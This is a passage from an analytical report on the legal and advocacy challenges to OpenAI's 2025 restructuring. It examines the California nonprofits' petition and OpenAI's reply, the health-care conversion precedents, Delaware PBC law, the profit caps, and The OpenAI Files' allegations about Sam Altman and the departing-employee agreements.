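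OpenAI does not seem to have answered any of the letters publicly. It gave The Markup no on-the-record comment on its structure in January 2025, and the formal response its lawyers sent Bonta that May addressed a petition from other groups.

Bonta's office did not publish a reply either. Weissman addressed the March and June letters to Bonta and to Christopher Lamerdin, the deputy attorney general who sent OpenAI the office's questions in December 2024. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half". That puts its start around April 2024, after Weissman's first two letters and months before Reuters reported the restructuring plan. The letters may have helped to prompt it, but so may Musk's lawsuit, and the start date is uncertain because Bonta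 was speaking in round numbers. Jennings began her review two months before Public Citizen first wrote to her.

Both officials rejected dissolution in practice. Jennings listed keeping the nonprofit in control among her three main aims, and the two offices let it receive the shares. Weissman called the outcome "impermissible" in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* and predicted that the OpenAI Foundation would behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good work in the company's interest. Not for Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter, was less hostile. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still described the result as contrary to the charitable mission but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, mainly because the PBC's directors must put the mission before shareholders when deciding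 on safety and security. Dissolution followed by a buyout would have removed that safeguard.

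## The April 2025 petition by California nonprofits and OpenAI's reply

Twenty-seven California foundations and community groups signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) on January 29, 2025. They wanted Bonta to delay the restructuring until OpenAI's charitable assets had been independently valued and its nonprofit was free of profit-seeking incentives. On April 9 they filed the formal complaint they had promised, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action*. More than 50 groups, including several unions, signed the 29-page petition.

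OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page answer, the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, on May 15. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, so the petition and the response addressed different plans. The lawyers nevertheless accused the petitioners of a "misconception" for writing that OpenAI meant to eliminate that control. As Obsolete pointed out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, that was OpenAI's plan when the petitioners wrote to Bonta.

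### The health-care conversions

The petitioners modelled their request on how states treated the many nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s. These conversions could have given shareholders businesses built up under tax exemption. State officials allowed the conversions on condition that the value of the charities' assets went into new foundations. The San Francisco Foundation counted more than 60 such foundations, with about $10 billion in total at the start.

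The case closest to OpenAI's was Blue Cross of California. In January 1993 it moved most of its managed care business into WellPoint, a for-profit subsidiary. Under pressure from the attorney general and the Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, Blue Cross agreed to fund two independent foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. Health Net, another large insurer, had to set up The California Wellness Foundation when it became a for-profit company.

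The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, which both signed the petition, had direct experience of the model. Six days after the petition, OpenAI named the advisers to a commission on its charitable work. They included Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment. Another former executive of that foundation convened the group.

In a footnote, OpenAI's lawyers objected to the comparison. They wrote that the nonprofit was not converting into anything, and that the health-care actions had relied on a statute, section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, that did not apply to OpenAI.

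They were right that section 5914 did not cover OpenAI. It requires a nonprofit that runs a health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before certain transactions, according to the SLIHCQ Database's *Cal. Corp. Code §§ 5913 through 5930*. Section 5916 requires the attorney general to hold a public meeting before deciding, according to the California Attorney General's copy of the *Corporations Code*. Nothing comparable applied to an AI charity, so Bonta would have had to go to court to stop OpenAI. A state bill, AB 501, would have blocked the restructuring, but its sponsor rewrote it to address aircraft liens, KQED reported in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

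The lawyers were probably wrong about the history, though. According to the San Francisco Foundation, the legislature passed the consent law in 1996 because conversions like these had become a public concern. So the law cannot have been the original source of the regulators' power over Blue Cross, which had moved its business three years earlier. A better objection would have been that an industry regulator oversaw Blue Cross, while no agency had similar power over AI companies.

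The claim that there was no conversion is also weaker than it looks. Blue Cross had transferred its business to a subsidiary, much as OpenAI did in 2019, and officials still made it pay. Fortune (2024) reported that some experts on nonprofits thought OpenAI's charity would have to receive fair market value for any assets it gave up, even if it continued to exist in some form.

### California's authority over a Delaware charity

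The petitioners first had to show that a California official could act against a Delaware corporation. They argued that California had the closer connection to the nonprofit's assets, and relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 decision by a California appeals court. The court recognised a "vital limitation" on the usual deference to the state of incorporation where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction.

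They also had a simpler argument, based on the state's charity supervision law. Section 12582.1 of the Government Code defines a charitable corporation to include a similar out-of-state corporation "doing business or holding property" in California for charitable purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit fits that definition, and a court could conclude this without weighing one state's interest against another's. OpenAI's lawyers answered neither argument.

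The petitioners had argued from the nonprofit's charter that a charitable trust existed. Under a 1953 California decision, *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society*, a charity that accepts assets holds them for its declared purposes, as if a donor had imposed that limit. OpenAI's lawyers assumed in their reply that a trust existed, without conceding that it did, and noted that Musk's lawsuit had put a related question before a court.

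Bonta's office seems to have already accepted the premise. In a December 2024 letter, a deputy attorney general cited clauses in OpenAI's articles that irrevocably dedicated its assets to its charitable purpose, KQED reported. In May 2026, the judge in Musk's lawsuit adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk's lawyers had argued that a trust arose from his $38 million in donations, Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, while the petitioners based their argument on the charter, which did not depend on any one donor.

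### The price of the 2019 transfer

The petitioners wrote that in 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, its work to date, its computing resources and most of its operations out of the nonprofit and into the capped-profit company. The work included OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing learning algorithms, and GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The petitioners considered all of this charitable property. Staff are not usually called property, since they can leave, but a buyer would pay more for a laboratory with its researchers in place.

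The petitioners conceded that the new structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. They objected to its terms, which let early investors make 100 times their money while, in the petitioners' view, the nonprofit carried the risk and waited for its return. They asked Bonta to find out whether anyone had negotiated those terms at arm's length.

OpenAI's reply disclosed that the nonprofit had received a capped stake in the company in exchange for "certain assets", in addition to its right to everything above the investors' caps. The board had commissioned an independent valuation, and OpenAI's lawyers said the capped stake matched the fair market value of the assets. This stake is probably the "small investment interest" that OpenAI mentioned in its tax returns. If it paid out alongside the investors' stakes, the petitioners were wrong to say the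 nonprofit would receive nothing until the investors had made their 100-fold return.

A fair exchange would be a good defence, but the lawyers did not give the figure, name the valuer or list the assets. The petitioners therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim, although Bonta could demand the valuation.

Valuing the research of a laboratory with almost no commercial products must have involved a lot of guesswork. The profit caps gave the nonprofit some protection if the 2019 price was too low, because it would receive any profits above them if the technology proved far more valuable than expected. OpenAI was now planning to remove the caps, so even if the 2019 price was fair, the nonprofit needed a fair price in 2025 for giving up its claim to those profits.

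OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that three of the cases cited in the petition did not resemble the creation of the capped-profit company. One concerned telemarketers who had solicited donations under false pretences. In *Lynch v. Spilman*, a nonprofit had allegedly given charitable assets to its members for nothing, and the *Pioneer Society* case involved an alleged transfer to members when a charity dissolved.

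The facts are very different, but the petitioners cited the cases for general rules about charitable property and the attorney general's duty to protect it. *Lynch* does not help prove a breach if OpenAI paid fair value in 2019, but it becomes more relevant if OpenAI paid much less, because private investors would then have received part of a charity's property for free.

OpenAI's lawyers went too far when they wrote that the petitioners "do not (and could not) contend" that anyone had diverted the nonprofit's equity to private purposes. The petitioners had complained that later deals diluted the nonprofit's share, and had questioned whether those deals involved full disclosure and arm's-length bargaining. OpenAI answered with a general assurance that it had negotiated all its arrangements with Microsoft at arm's length.

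### Whether OpenAI reported the transfer

The petitioners added that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to the attorney general under section 5913 of the Corporations Code. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had announced the new structure publicly and reported it to the attorney general's office. They cited an annual registration report dated November 30, 2020, as proof.

That filing cannot be the notice the petitioners meant. *Corporations Code section 5913* (Public.Law) requires a corporation to notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of "all or substantially all of its assets". OpenAI announced the capped-profit company on March 11, 2019, more than 20 months before the date on the filing. The filing is also a routine annual report that every registered charity must submit, according to the registration paperwork that OpenAI (2017) filed with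 the state. The California Attorney General's regulations cover notices of large asset transfers in a separate section, which suggests that the annual report was not meant to replace them.

OpenAI's lawyers did not claim that the company had given advance notice, and did not quote what the 2020 report said about the transfer. OpenAI probably sent no notice in early 2019, since its lawyers would surely have cited one.

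It is less clear whether the duty applied, because it covers only transfers of "substantially all" of the assets, and OpenAI's lawyers spoke of "certain assets". But they also said the nonprofit's charitable assets now consisted principally of its stakes in the company, as one would expect if it had handed over nearly everything else. The nonprofit's spending also fell by 94% between 2018 and 2019.

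OpenAI could have made a better defence by arguing that section 5913 does not apply to its nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation. Counsel Stack's *California § 5913* lists the section in the part of the code on nonprofit public benefit corporations, California's own legal form for charities. The charity supervision law expressly covers out-of-state corporations, but section 5913 refers only to "a corporation", and the petitioners did not explain why that should include one from Delaware. The section also makes exceptions for transactions in the usual course of a charity's activities and for cases where the attorney general has waived the notice.

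Even a clear violation of section 5913 would not in itself have made the transfer unlawful, because the section requires notice, not consent. But without the 20 days' warning, the attorney general would have lost the chance to ask for the valuation before the assets moved, when the terms would have been much easier to change.

### The board's defeat as a loss of control

The petitioners accepted that the board's control made the 2019 structure lawful, so they needed to show that the board had lost that control. Like Public Citizen, they relied on the events of November 2023. Weissman thought the board's defeat justified dissolving the nonprofit, while the petitioners argued that it removed the condition that had made the 2019 transfer acceptable, so the charity's assets no longer had the protection the law required.

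They described two reasons for the board's distrust of Altman. He had allegedly misled directors about how limited OpenAI's safety processes were, and he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023.

The petitioners made an obvious mistake when they wrote that the board had learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The article they cited and Toner's complaint were both about ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The error doesn't change the argument, but they should have got it right, because the incident was among their best evidence that managers kept the board uninformed.

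OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever". It had added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. They called it an "outrageous claim" that employees had backed Altman to protect their own money.

A former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that this denial was "a blatant lie". Employees were selling shares at the time, some had millions of dollars at stake, and they had discussed how his dismissal would affect the sale. The former employee also said that many colleagues didn't trust Altman but signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This is one person's recollection, and it only partly supports the petitioners. Money clearly mattered, but an employee who cared only about the mission might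 also have signed to keep OpenAI alive.

OpenAI's new policies do not show that the board could now remove Altman if it wanted to. The petitioners, however, did not establish that losing one confrontation amounts to losing legal control. They relied on *St. David's Health Care System v. United States*, a federal tax case about a hospital partnership, but the nonprofit's formal powers over OpenAI were the same after November 2023 as before. Later testimony gives their broader worry some support. Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, a director at the time of the dismissal, told the jury in Musk's case about growing doubts that the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit.

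### The purpose clause and *Queen of Angels*

In 2020 OpenAI removed its commitment to seek to open-source technology from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The petitioners argued that this diverted charitable assets, and they relied on the 1977 case *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*. In that case, a California appeals court ruled that a corporation that had run a hospital for many years could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. The court held that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use", because a charity's assets have to serve the particular purposes in its charter.

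The petitioners concluded from this that even if the nonprofit could change its purpose for the future, it could not apply the new purpose to donations it had already received or to products it had developed with them. Those donations were small by OpenAI's standards, but if the trust also covers the products, it might extend to much of what OpenAI has built since.

The petitioners cited timing as evidence of OpenAI's motive. Soon after Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI dropped open source and gave Microsoft exclusive rights to offer its technology. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI was also publicly worried in 2019 about people misusing its models, and had released GPT-2 in stages for that reason.

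*Queen of Angels* fits this amendment poorly. The hospital corporation wanted to spend its assets on a different kind of service, while OpenAI continued its AI research and changed how it would share the results. The original promise also applied only "when applicable". The petitioners used the amendment mainly as evidence that the directors were serving investors. They did not ask Bonta to restore the clause or make OpenAI publish its models.

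*Queen of Angels* would have been more useful against the December 2024 plan, under which a charity that had controlled the development of advanced AI would instead have made grants for health care, education and science. That change looks much more like giving up a hospital to fund clinics, and fits Chan Loui's view that the plan amounted to a change of purpose. The petitioners did not cite the case in their section on the plan.

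OpenAI's lawyers mentioned neither the case nor the amendment. They wrote that the founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and quoted OpenAI's 2018 Charter as evidence. The 2015 certificate does not mention AGI. By presenting the later wording as the original mission, the lawyers avoided having to explain why OpenAI had changed it.

### The planned end of nonprofit control

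The petitioners saved their strongest language for the December 2024 plan, which they considered a breach of charitable trust on its face. They found that Delaware law does little to enforce the balance a PBC's directors must strike between shareholders, the public benefit and others the company affects:

- Directors have no duty to the public as a result of the public benefit provisions.
- A failure to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith.
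- Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the attorney general cannot.

The petitioners concluded that a PBC is allowed to pursue the public good, while a charity is required to. The foundations' January letter had made the point about enforcement with only the placeholder "CITE" for the legal reference. The April petition cited the statute, section 367 of Delaware's corporation law.

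By the time OpenAI's lawyers replied, the May plan had replaced the December plan. They wrote that under the new plan, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including any sale of the company or change to its mission.

They did not dispute the petitioners' reading of PBC law and confirmed that directors would have to balance the three interests. In the capped-profit company, by contrast, the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Obsolete reported that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its public benefit.

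### What the petitioners asked for

The petitioners asked Bonta for an investigation with forensic accounting, followed by a lawsuit to secure:

- a halt to the restructuring until OpenAI had fully dealt with the concerns about assets, control and purpose
- an account of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed
- a valuation that included the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and came to at least $97.4 billion
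- the transfer of all the charitable assets to new or existing charities that were independent of OpenAI and able to pursue its charitable purposes

The $97.4 billion minimum was what Musk and a group of investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers called the offer a sham and argued that it would be irrelevant even if genuine, because control was no longer changing hands. A rival's bid during a lawsuit is poor evidence of a fair price, but using it did no lasting damage to the petitioners' case, because OpenAI itself valued the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion four months later.

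The petitioners' publicity was less careful. In *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the San Francisco Foundation put the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, and its chief executive, Fred Blackwell, spoke of "over $300 billion". But $300 billion was the valuation of the entire business, in which Microsoft and other investors had large stakes. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the complaint in the petition that the nonprofit would receive no more than 2% of profits for the foreseeable future.

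The last request, to transfer the assets, went further than the January letter. Blackwell told KQED that the group did not oppose conversions in principle but wanted proper accounting and "an independent entity that comes out the other end". This was the health-care model, in which the business leaves the nonprofit and a foundation keeps the money. Fortune contrasted the petitioners, who were interested in fair value, with the former OpenAI employees and others who signed an open letter two weeks later and cared mainly about who would control AGI.

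The petitioners did not fully reconcile the model with their legal argument. They wrote that ending the nonprofit's control would do "irreparable harm", which implies that no payment could make up for it. They were also unclear about whether the new charities would inherit control of OpenAI or only be paid for its loss. Under *Queen of Angels*, those charities would have to use the assets for OpenAI's purpose. The petitioners did require recipients to have the skills to advance that purpose, but few of the signatories specialised in AI, and the field had no obvious counterpart to the foundations created by the health-care conversions.

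Bonta did not have to grant the petition's requests, but Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described it as a formal step that would require him to respond.

### Which arguments survived May 5

The May 5 change addressed the complaint that the nonprofit would lose formal control of OpenAI. It also made the requested injunction obsolete as written, because OpenAI had withdrawn the plan the petitioners wanted to stop.

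OpenAI's reply weakened the argument about PBC law but did not refute it. As a large shareholder, the nonprofit could presumably sue the PBC's directors for ignoring the public benefit, or replace them. Either step would depend on the nonprofit's own board being willing to act, which the petitioners had doubted since November 2023. On the day of the announcement, Blackwell said in a statement collected in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* that OpenAI had not addressed "the fundamental problem" of the nonprofit's independence from profit-seeking.

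The argument about price still largely held. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the request for a valuation because it assumed a change of control, but they wrote in the same letter that the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for a "substantial equity stake" in the PBC. The exchange needed a fair price whoever controlled the company, and the nonprofit was giving up its claim to all profits above the caps. The lawyers did not say how large the new stake would be or how it would be set. SoftBank, which had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring, did not seem worried by the new plan. According to Obsolete, its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from the investor's perspective.

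The new plan could not resolve the arguments about 2019 and 2020, because they concerned past events. The open-source claim was weak from the start. The 2019 transfer still deserved an investigation, mainly because OpenAI held the valuation that would justify the transfer.

OpenAI's lawyers also suggested in their reply that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing members of the coalition to propose a partnership built on trust. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity forwarded the reply and the proposal to Obsolete, complaining that the company was implying the coalition worked with Musk. The lawyers offered no evidence of this, and the petitioners' demand for independent charities would not have given a competitor any of OpenAI's assets.

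The coalition met Bonta in May 2025 and sent him an urgent letter in June, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. In May 2026, six months after the restructuring closed, the coalition was still asking him for an independent valuation and a review of whether the nonprofit's board was independent enough, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Its list of requests no longer included moving the assets to other charities.

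## The OpenAI Files

Public Citizen and the California petitioners had written to state officials, but *The OpenAI Files* (2025) was a website for the public. Two watchdogs, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on June 18, 2025, five weeks after OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition. It described OpenAI as a company that had spent years retreating from its promises, and it addressed its proposals for reform to OpenAI itself. It offered no new legal theory, but along with the argument about corporate structure it gave a much fuller account of how Altman ran the company and how the company treated its staff.

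### How Johnston put it together

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024 and was its only employee, though it relies on unpaid volunteers for most of its campaigns. According to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), he had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month working on the report. The report ran to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. The groups counted more than 200 sources in their press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The sources included corporate disclosures, lawsuits, open letters, news reports and statements by dozens of former employees.

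The groups sorted this material into four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and the financial conflicts of interest of Altman and other directors.

Very little of the material in the OpenAI Files was new. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that the media had already reported much of it. Each quotation from a former OpenAI leader on the home page cites a published source, such as The Atlantic or a post on X. The Decoder's short launch notice, *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025), described the contents as "internal documents", which makes the site sound more like a leak than it was.

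Johnston's material included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). These conversations may have helped him decide where to look, but the groups did not base their headline findings on anonymous sources of their own.

The original material in "The OpenAI Files" is mostly analysis. It includes charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and a list of Altman's investments, both of which The Verge described as the groups' "best guess". The report also pairs OpenAI's old statements with its new ones to show what changed.

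Johnston called the site "an archival project" and told The Verge that he wanted readers to draw their own conclusions, but the groups also stated theirs. On the home page they called the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said in the press release that the research showed Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". The site is a useful index to the evidence, but it also argues a case against OpenAI.

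### Whether a PBC weakens the nonprofit's control

By June 2025, OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The groups replied that OpenAI was claiming to preserve that control "while potentially disempowering the nonprofit".

Their argument depends on who manages each kind of company. The nonprofit had full management control of the capped-profit company, so its board could make or block any decision. A PBC's own directors run it. The nonprofit would choose them but would no longer make decisions itself. Not For Private Gain had told the attorneys general in May that these directors would have no fiduciary duty to put the mission above investors' interests.

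If the nonprofit's board thought a new model was too dangerous to release, it could block the release in the capped-profit company. In an ordinary PBC, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them, and directors who released the model anyway could defend their decision as a reasonable balance between safety and profit. According to The Fletcher School, a PBC's board decides for itself how to weigh the interests it must consider.

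The nonprofit's power to replace directors is still strong, since directors have good reason to listen to a body that can dismiss them at will. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* raised a different worry. OpenAI had promised the nonprofit "access" to the PBC's technology, which suggested that the charity would hold something like a licence, as OpenAI's commercial partners do, and would no longer own or control the technology.

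The groups correctly described how PBC law works by default. "Potentially" was also accurate, because whether the change would disempower the nonprofit depended on terms OpenAI had not yet settled with the attorneys general. In October 2025 the attorneys general secured an exception requiring the mission to come first on safety and security, but the balancing rule still applies to other decisions.

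The site's best evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed is a pair of quotations. In 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the capped-profit company to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024, it wrote that a PBC has to "balance" the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. OpenAI abandoned the December plan in May, but the second quotation remained accurate because the new plan also used a PBC.

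The groups also claimed that investors had forced the change, and the evidence for this is good. Fortune (2026) reported that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured and let investors hold shares without profit caps. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), OpenAI had two years to do so, longer than it had under the later round led by SoftBank. OpenAI and the groups agreed about what the investors wanted, although OpenAI said it needed the money and the groups called the change appeasement.

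The press release was less precise than the report. In it, Johnston said that OpenAI's structure created "a legal obligation to every reader of this report", and that the restructuring might deprive each of them of a share of the future they had been entitled to. Readers had no such entitlement. Any profits above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit for its charitable purposes, and enforcing those purposes was almost entirely up to the attorneys general.

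The groups made the same historical mistake as OpenAI's lawyers. They wrote that the commitment to make AGI benefit all of humanity was "baked into the founding documents", but OpenAI adopted that wording only in 2020.

### The profit cap

The groups gave the profit cap more attention than the earlier complainants had. They described it as a way to ensure that the proceeds would go to humanity if OpenAI built AI that could automate all human labor. Altman had given a similar reason in 2020, in a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. He said a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value", roughly everything of value that anyone could ever reach, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

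A first-round investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would belong to the nonprofit.

An online post, *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, explains that OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now". At nine times, a $10 million investment could return no more than $90 million. The groups correctly described 100 times as the maximum, but readers could easily take it for the usual figure, and many people wrongly assumed that it applied to every investor.

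The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had then loosened the cap, letting it rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. OpenAI has never discussed or acknowledged the change, according to the same post. Some coverage of the Files confused the dates. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* described OpenAI as allowing annual increases "by 2023", but the press reported the change that year, and the first increase was not due until 2025.

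A 20% increase sounds modest, but it compounds. For a first-round investor who put in $10 million, the limits would be:

| Annual increases | Cap as a multiple of the investment | Most the investor could take out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 120 | $1.2 billion |
| 5 | 249 | $2.5 billion |
| 10 | 619 | $6.2 billion |
| 20 | 3,834 | $38.3 billion |

After ten increases of 20%, the cap would be about 6.2 times its starting level. An investment that grows by 20% a year reaches a fixed cap of 100 times its original value after a little over 25 years. If the cap also grows by 20% a year, the investment never reaches it, and the nonprofit never gets the excess.

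OpenAI abolished the caps when the restructuring closed in October 2025, so the rule can have raised them at most once. The rule may still have affected the price, because it reduced the value of the nonprofit's claim to future profits just before the nonprofit had to exchange that claim for shares. If the reports were right, somebody on the nonprofit's side presumably agreed to the rule, and outsiders do not know what the nonprofit received in return. Neither the petitioners nor Public Citizen had raised this with the attorneys general, although it was a better example of value moving to investors than some of those they used.

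OpenAI said in May 2025 that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. This fairly answers Altman's worry from 2020, because no single group of investors is likely to own everything if several companies share the market.

Competition is a weaker reason for the nonprofit to give up its claim. If competition keeps profits modest, the caps cost investors little, so investors who insist on removing them must think they could lose money because of them. They could think so without believing in anything as dramatic as Altman's scenario. A cap at a single-digit multiple might limit returns after a few good years, and even the first investors may have been close to their cap. If they invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less, the $300 billion valuation of spring 2025 was at least 100 times that,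 although later share issues would have reduced their stake.

Instead of the profits above the caps, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

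Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Call the total value it produces for its owners *V*, and the most that investors and employees could have taken out under the caps *C*. Leaving aside the warrant, the nonprofit's own small capped stake and any later dilution, the nonprofit would receive:

- under the caps: *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*
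- under the new structure: 0.26 × *V*

The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. If *C* were $1 trillion and OpenAI produced exactly that much, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps and $260 billion under the new structure. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion instead, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion under the new structure, plus whatever the warrant added. The new structure is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders talked about. The groups cared most about that extreme case, which the cap was designed for. Nobody outside the company can say how likely that case was, because *C* isn't public.

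### What former leaders said about Altman

The two best-known quotations on the site are about Altman, and both first appeared in an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic on May 15, 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly said in 2023, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, reportedly did not think that Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

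The groups also reproduced a December 2023 Washington Post story by Nitasha Tiku, in which senior employees accused Altman of psychologically abusive behavior. Nolan noted that, according to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" to people around them after leaving OpenAI in 2020. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his account needs more caution than one from someone without a rival company.

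Murati and Sutskever are stronger witnesses because both worked closely with Altman and, unlike the Amodeis, were still at OpenAI when they made these remarks. But they joined the staff in calling for his return in November 2023, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Neither fact refutes what they reportedly said, because an executive can distrust the boss and still want him back rather than lose the company, as many employees apparently did.

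The groups also made more specific allegations. *The OpenAI Files*, a summary of the site by Filonov, a journalist who covers start-ups, lists two false statements that Altman allegedly made to directors: that lawyers had approved an exception to the safety process, and that one director wanted another removed. According to a separate account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

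These allegations matter more to the legal dispute than remarks about Altman's character. A nonprofit board can only supervise a company if managers tell it the truth, and an investigator could check a committee's approvals.

The groups also wrote that people had tried to remove Altman from all three of his major projects. Senior staff at his first start-up twice asked its board to dismiss him, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator allegedly forced him out for absenteeism and putting his own enrichment first. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham denied in 2024 that the accelerator had fired Altman, saying it had only asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

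OpenAI's main answer on leadership came 15 months before the site appeared. The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that the old directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". It also found that they had not realised how much the dismissal would destabilise the company and had not let Altman respond to their concerns first.

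OpenAI's defenders could reasonably cite the review to criticise the old board's process, but it is much less useful for defending Altman's honesty, because a chief executive can mislead directors without obliging them to fire him. OpenAI published only a summary. Techzine later reported that WilmerHale had released no written report and had closed the inquiry without clear findings on the integrity allegations, and that six people involved in the inquiry thought it looked designed to limit transparency.

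Later evidence has mostly supported the groups' account of what Altman's colleagues thought of him. In October 2025, Sutskever confirmed in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on Sutskever's memos and, as Tech Brew reported, more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. The memos ran to about 70 pages and drew on Slack messages and personnel documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Murati told The New Yorker on the record that she had shared what she was seeing with the board.

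The witnesses were not independent of each other, however. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes Murati, Toner and Sutskever as documenting Altman's actions in the same period, and Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion separately. It is well established that senior colleagues distrusted Altman and told the directors so. It is less certain that he deliberately deceived the board on each occasion, and WilmerHale's summary did not settle the question.

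### The non-disparagement agreements

The clearest wrongdoing on the site concerns the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. One clause forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and another forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Many employees had earned much of their pay in equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. According to the May 2024 Vox article that the groups quoted, anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

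The agreement was hard to refuse because OpenAI was threatening to take back equity that people had already earned. Companies often offer extra severance pay in return for silence, but an employee who declines that offer is no worse off.

Within days of the first reports, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the provision and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

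The groups disputed Altman's claim that he had not known. Vox had found his April 2023 signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to cancel former employees' equity. The signature shows that he approved the power and had the chance to understand it, but it doesn't prove that he knew how staff were using it against people who left, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Still, ignorance would be an awkward defence for a chief executive, particularly on a matter of his own employees' pay.

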